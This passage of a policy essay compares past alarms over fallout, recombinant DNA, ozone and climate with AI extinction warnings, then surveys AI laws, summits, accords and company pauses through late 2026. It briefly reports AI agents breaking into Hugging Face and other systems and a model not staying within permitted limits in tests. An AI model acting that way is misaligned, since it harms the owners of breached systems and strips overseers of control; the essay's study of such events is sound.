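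The biologists' good record covers only accidents. The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda, and in those years Soviet scientists were secretly starting to use genetic engineering to make them. AI researchers also couldn't easily copy the mouse experiment, because testing whether people can control a superintelligence would be dangerous if they can't.

### The ozone layer

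In June 1974, a month before Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators might destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The gases, called chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs, are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

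Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again. A single one can destroy something like 100,000 ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised to stop making CFCs if scientists proved them harmful, but its chairman reportedly called the theory a science fiction tale. American consumers could buy roll-on deodorants and pump sprays that worked about as well, and sales of CFC sprays fell sharply before there was proof of harm. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Once this most familiar source of the danger had gone, the public lost interest, as it had with nuclear testing. DuPont's search for substitutes also faded, while manufacturers used more and more CFCs in refrigerators, foam and electronics.

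In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna on protecting the ozone layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

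Delegates negotiating the ozone treaty deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions because scientists didn't yet know what had caused it, according to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. The hole must have made them more anxious all the same. A lawsuit by environmentalists had also put the US government under a deadline to decide on new rules. Ridicule helped the treaty too. When newspapers reported that Reagan's interior secretary preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty, cartoonists made fun of him, though he said he had been misrepresented.

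The industry had changed its position in 1986, when DuPont accepted the need for international limits. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and any company could make them because the patents had expired. Customers would pay more for new chemicals only if governments restricted the old ones. DuPont estimated that substitutes for refrigerators would take about five years to develop, so the substitutes were only partly ready when the diplomats signed the treaty. The political scientist Edward Parson argues that the treaty produced much of the technology by giving companies a reason to look for it.

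The evidence from Antarctica probably did more to strengthen the treaty than to create it. By early 1988, measurements from aircraft had shown that chlorine was destroying the ozone, and DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs. Governments had agreed to review the limits regularly in light of new research, and in 1990 they replaced the treaty's 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Every country has since joined the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the globe by about 2040 and over Antarctica by the 2060s.

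### What AI shares with them

| | Nuclear fallout | Missiles in Europe | Recombinant DNA | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Scientists, then campaigners | Campaigners | The researchers themselves | Two chemists |
| Visible evidence | Sick fishermen, strontium in milk | New missiles, but no war | None | None until 1985 |
| Available remedy | Testing underground | Removing the missiles | Sealed laboratories, weakened bacteria | Easy for spray cans, harder for refrigerators |
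| Those with most to lose | Weapons laboratories, opposed | The military, mostly opposed | Almost no industry yet | Manufacturers, opposed until 1986 |
| Delay | 9 years (1954–1963) | 6 years (1981–1987) | 2 years (1974–1976) | 13 years (1974–1987) |
| Durability | Treaty still in force | US left in 2019 | Rules soon relaxed | Limits tightened repeatedly |

The intervals in the table depend on which event one counts from. The Montreal Protocol came just over two years after the discovery of the ozone hole.

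Warnings about AI are most like those about recombinant DNA, because many of the people giving them build the technology and they have little direct evidence. But the politics of AI are much closer to those of nuclear weapons. Kennedy could stop testing in the air because the Soviets stopped too, and Americans opposed stopping first. Trump makes the same argument about AI and China. A government that wanted to check a rival's promise could watch for large data centres, which use enormous amounts of electricity, but it would struggle to tell what was running inside them. Underground nuclear tests were a simpler problem to verify, and the negotiators of 1963 still left them out of the test ban because of it.

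AI has no substitute as convenient as the chemicals that replaced CFCs. DuPont could sell its customers another chemical for the same refrigerator. Tegmark has proposed that companies build specialised AI tools, for instance to find new drugs, instead of superintelligence. Those tools might meet a hospital's needs, but they would not satisfy an investor who is paying for a machine that can do every job.

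The fallout treaty and the spray-can ban also suggest that the public can lose interest in a larger danger once its most visible harm is remedied. With AI, that harm might be a chatbot that hurts children or a data centre that raises electricity bills.

### Alarms that didn't work

All these cases ended in action, which is why people remember and cite them. A fair estimate of what alarm achieves would also have to include the many alarms that failed. For example, in 1924 several workers at a New Jersey refinery went mad and died after handling the lead compound that oil companies added to petrol. New York newspapers put the story on their front pages, and some cities banned leaded petrol. A government committee then found no good reason to prohibit it, and American drivers could buy it until 1996.

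The alarm about climate change is the most important failure, because it had nearly everything the ozone campaign had. In June 1988, during a heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the world was warming and that natural variation wasn't the cause. His testimony received enormous coverage. Governments set up an international panel of scientists that year and signed a treaty in 1992, but it contained no binding cuts. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which was adopted later that year. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than when Hansen spoke.

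In 1989 about six in ten Americans told Gallup that they worried about global warming at least a fair amount, and the share was similar more than thirty years later. But few Americans rank it above other issues. Climate change is therefore better evidence that worrying about an issue isn't enough to change policy than that making it a top priority isn't enough.

The treaties' costs and benefits explain more of the difference in how the United States responded to them. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates of both for the country. The Montreal Protocol would cost about $21 billion and bring benefits worth over $3 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The Kyoto Protocol would cost about $325 billion and bring benefits worth $12 billion. Such figures are rough, but they help to explain why Reagan, who disliked regulation, supported the first treaty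 and senators of both parties rejected the idea of the second. For AI, governments don't have even rough figures that both sides accept, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would spend almost any amount to reduce it, while someone who puts it near zero would spend nothing.

Climate policy has partly worked. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990, and solar power has become cheap, partly because Germany and China subsidised it for years. Governments find it easier to restrict fossil fuels now that alternatives exist, just as substitutes made it easier to restrict CFCs. But it took about thirty years after Hansen's testimony to reach this point.

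## What has attention to AI extinction risk changed in policy so far?

Governments reacted to the AI warnings of 2023 much faster than they had to Hansen's testimony on climate change, but mostly with non-binding measures. Within six months of the extinction statement, Britain had held an international summit on advanced AI and set up an institute to test it, and President Joe Biden had signed a long executive order on AI. But by early December 2026, no major government had limited how capable an AI system may be, and the US Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models.

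Timing alone is weak evidence that the warnings caused any of these steps, because ChatGPT had already worried officials. The evidence is stronger when officials quote a warning or adopt a rule that would make little sense without a fear of losing control of AI.

### Six months in 2023

Two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, and only then did Altman say that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

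He also asked for an agency to license the most powerful models. Bengio and Amodei testified to the same subcommittee in July. That autumn, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI, one of them partly about "doomsday scenarios". So by then senators were discussing extinction as a policy question. But when Schumer and three colleagues published their plan in May 2024, its most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development, and the Senate never voted on licensing.

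The warnings influenced policy most clearly in Britain, although the government had started acting before them. In April 2023, five weeks before the statement, it promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. Sunak announced the summit eight days after the statement, and in a speech that October he quoted its one sentence in full and announced the AI Safety Institute. He also said that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Sunak also wanted to make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation.

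At the summit, held at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They mentioned problems of control but not extinction, and promised only to cooperate and meet again.

Biden had signed his order two days earlier. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. It covered models that might evade human control by deception. The reporting requirement was binding, but much of the order dealt with discrimination, jobs and consumer protection. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told a reporter that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and that it had given him plenty more to worry about.

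### What was left when attention fell

The hosts of the next large summit, in Paris in February 2025, dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Britain objected that it said too little about national security and how the world should govern AI. Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

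Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The order ended because the Democrats lost the election, and nobody had to argue that the danger had become smaller.

The new institutions lasted longer than the order. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported more than 200 hires to work on AI across the government. Biden's administration had also founded an AI safety institute, which Trump's administration kept but renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The British institute also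 kept testing models, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under human control. As Downs would have expected, both governments still employed people who could look for the danger, even though they had stopped talking about safety.

Some of the Bletchley declaration's wording also ended up in a binding law, the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for models such as GPT-4, and legislators added them after ChatGPT came out. In the preamble, they explained those rules using the declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The official code of practice for the largest models lists loss of control as one of four dangers that companies must assess. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. The EU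 would very probably have regulated these models anyway, but perhaps without asking companies to assess loss of control.

### State laws

The bill most directly linked to the extinction statement is California's SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and one of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement. Companies that spent over $100 million training a model would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The attorney general could have sued them if the model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

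OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress opposed the bill. Musk supported it, and after winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and asked a group of experts to suggest a better approach.

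Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and not retaliate against whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and one of the causes it lists is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. This clause shows the influence of people who fear extinction more clearly than a general reporting duty would. But SB 53 doesn't include the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

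Legislators passed SB 53, the first American law aimed at catastrophes from advanced AI, on 13 September 2025. That was three days before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out and a month before the superintelligence statement, so that autumn's publicity did not contribute to the law. It grew out of a bill drafted during the previous wave of attention and repeatedly revised after the veto.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with California's wording and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Culpepper would have predicted that companies couldn't stop the law but could weaken it while few voters were watching.

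Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026, and California added more AI laws that September. The Californian laws can't be credited to Coxon, because legislators must have settled the wording before he resigned. The state's constitution bars them from passing most bills after 31 August in an election year.

### A proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest in putting the warnings into legislation. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passed a law on AI's dangers. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, quotes Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon" and a line from Amodei's January essay. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, an announcement from Sanders' office, also cites as evidence the pause letter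 of 2023, which had failed to bring about a pause.

On 3 September Sanders announced that he would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to do so. He repeated the promise the day after Coxon's posts, but they can't have given him the idea, because he had already announced it. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he and Greg Casar justified the ban by saying that AI agents had broken out of their makers' control that summer, and that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had failed to honour earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous.

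They introduced the bill on 23 September. In Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, superintelligence means either of two things:

1. an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so;
2. an AI system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity".

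Only a legislator who shared Tegmark's fear would write the second definition. The sponsors express that fear in a press release, where Sanders calls AI "an existential threat to humanity" (reprinted in Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about twice that, so the pause would cover even new models no more powerful than GPT-4, which prompted the 2023 letter.

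Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. Some allies had reservations. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Both versions of the bill are in committee.

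The panic came at a bad time for passing any bill, because members of Congress were about to leave to campaign. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until they had passed AI safeguards. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut". According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs. In Kingdon's terms, officials had a problem and several proposals, but no political majority.

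### The accord and the diplomats

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and give the results to a board committee. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

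The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps. But *What's In A Name?* (2026), by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that hasn't signed. If a model hurts someone in 2028, for example, a court might ask why its developer had no outside auditor.

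The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* described the meeting as "aimed at addressing Americans' fears about the technology". Those fears included data centres as well as extinction, and the midterms were five weeks away. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials had met the leading companies in early August about rules for the most advanced models, so the government was working on an arrangement before the panic began. The panic probably made the accord more public and more urgent.

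The Trump administration has so far followed up on the accord. Trump soon announced a "Super Intelligence Force", and on 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will at least be able to see which companies have met these deadlines.

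On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. The change could make a ban harder to pass, because if Congress accepted a definition that covered every chatbot, Sanders would need another term for what he wants to ban.

Diplomats have agreed on less. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the day Sanders introduced his bill, and Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives were urging the UN to act. A founder of Anthropic had also briefed the council in July 2023, but neither briefing imposed any obligations. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called at the UN for "a single set of global principles and standards". His party promised in its 2024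 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by September 2026.

Two days after the briefing, following Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An incident channel makes sense if one country's AI agents might break into the other's computers, which was easy to imagine after the events of the summer. The channel does not limit what either country builds, and the two governments were also discussing trade, which gave them other reasons to reach an agreement.

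### Congress after the midterms

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in January 2027. Even if they all agreed, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and 11 to override a Trump veto. One new member is Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many proposals. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Representative Ro Khanna plans to forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist. Ted Lieu's bill would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems, much as SB 1047 would have.

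The FRONTIER Act is more likely to pass than any ban. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had circulated a draft by early June and introduced the bill on 23 July. It would require large developers to report incidents, assess their models' risks and hire independent auditors. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would be stronger than any in the state laws, but its effect would depend on the secretary's willingness to use it. Obernolte said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the country the global leader in AI.

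More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen. But Democrats haven't agreed on who should write AI legislation. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own authority. This is consistent with Baumgartner and Jones's work, since existing committees have less control over a subject once it has its own committee.

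Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a law should contain. One researcher suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March plan, which covers children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education. A law limited to those subjects could pass without addressing extinction risk. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign of at least a million dollars to halt all frontier AI development. It is modelled on the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which no government ever adopted.

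The AI measure with the most momentum in December was a set of limits on chip exports. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Fewer chips might slow Chinese AI, but legislators can vote for such a ban because they want America to win a race, even if they don't fear superintelligence.

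### What the companies did

AI companies can stop work on a model much faster than a legislature can act, and several have. They seem to have paused more because of what they found in their own systems than because of public opinion. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had stopped outside cyber tests of its models and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, after finding break-ins by its own models. Both announcements came before Coxon resigned.

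In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model that had reportedly not stayed reliably within its permitted limits in internal tests. After the panic, another accident would have done more damage, so publicity may have made OpenAI more cautious. But other companies kept releasing models that month, which suggests that the test results mattered more than the publicity.

Public attention explains more of the promises to admit outside evaluators. Amodei made his promise in an essay responding to Coxon, and Altman publicly matched it. A company lets in outside evaluators largely so that other people will believe what it says, whereas a company that finds a fault in its model has a reason to stop even if no one is watching.

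Companies' promises about the future have been less reliable. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped that promise from its policy in February 2026, reserving the right to continue if it had no significant lead over its competitors. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish limits beyond which they would not develop a model, but several missed the deadline they had agreed to. California law now requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them, though the companies still choose the limits in those plans.

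### Lobbying and the race

Attention to AI extinction risk has also attracted some powerful opponents. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, the political fund to which Brockman contributed, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic responded by giving $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. This spending shows that the industry thinks these laws matter, which it had less reason to think when people didn't take the subject seriously.

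The largest fight has been over whether states may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, but senators were thinking largely about children, artists and states' rights. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Early versions of the FRONTIER Act would also have blocked states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan changed the bill so that stricter state laws would survive.

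This campaign defeated a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator of his own party by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to reintroduce the bill. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but opposing the White House on AI didn't stop him from winning.

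Warnings about superintelligence can also persuade a government to build it first. A government that believes such a machine could overpower everyone may fear most that a rival will own it. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence". But he didn't seem to know what researchers mean by the word, and he had talked about beating China for years. Commercial and military rivalry would explain his position even without warnings about extinction.

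### How much did the warnings cause?

| Step | Danger named | Binding | What became of it | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm, control | No | Later summits changed the subject | Sunak's ambitions for Britain |
| British institute, 2023 | Extinction, in Sunak's speech | No power over companies | Renamed, still testing | Money promised before the statement |
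| Biden's order, 2023 | Evading human control | Yes, reporting | Revoked after 15 months | ChatGPT, bias, jobs |
| EU rules for large models, 2024 | Loss of control | Yes | In force | A law already under way |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Mass casualties | Would have been | Vetoed | Few other causes |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Evading control | Yes, mostly disclosure | In force, copied by New York | The veto and the experts' report |
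| Ban on superintelligence, 2026 | Disempowerment of humanity | Would be | In committee | The summer's break-ins |
| White House accord, 2026 | Hacking, weapons | No | First deadlines in December | Midterms, data centres |

Even if no eminent person had mentioned extinction in 2023, Biden would probably still have signed some order on AI after ChatGPT came out, and the EU would probably still have finished its law. Without those warnings, it is much harder to imagine a summit on the most advanced models, an institute that tests whether they would escape control, or a Californian law about a model evading its developer. Many of the people who pressed for these measures had signed the statement on extinction risk. The measures changed what governments look for and what companies must disclose, but they have not forced anyone to stop building anything.

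If the agents had still broken into Hugging Face in 2026 but Coxon and Hubinger had kept quiet, the accord might have come later or in private. By the time they spoke out, the FRONTIER Act existed, Sanders had announced his ban, and two companies had paused some of their work. So the September panic has changed policy much less than the volume of talk would suggest, although three months is a short time to pass a law.

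Attention to AI extinction risk may have changed the FRONTIER Act, the bill with the best chance of passing. In the autumn, Amodei and others warned repeatedly that AI was beginning to take over its own development. In November, Trahan added a requirement that companies disclose recursive self-improvement and let auditors examine it.
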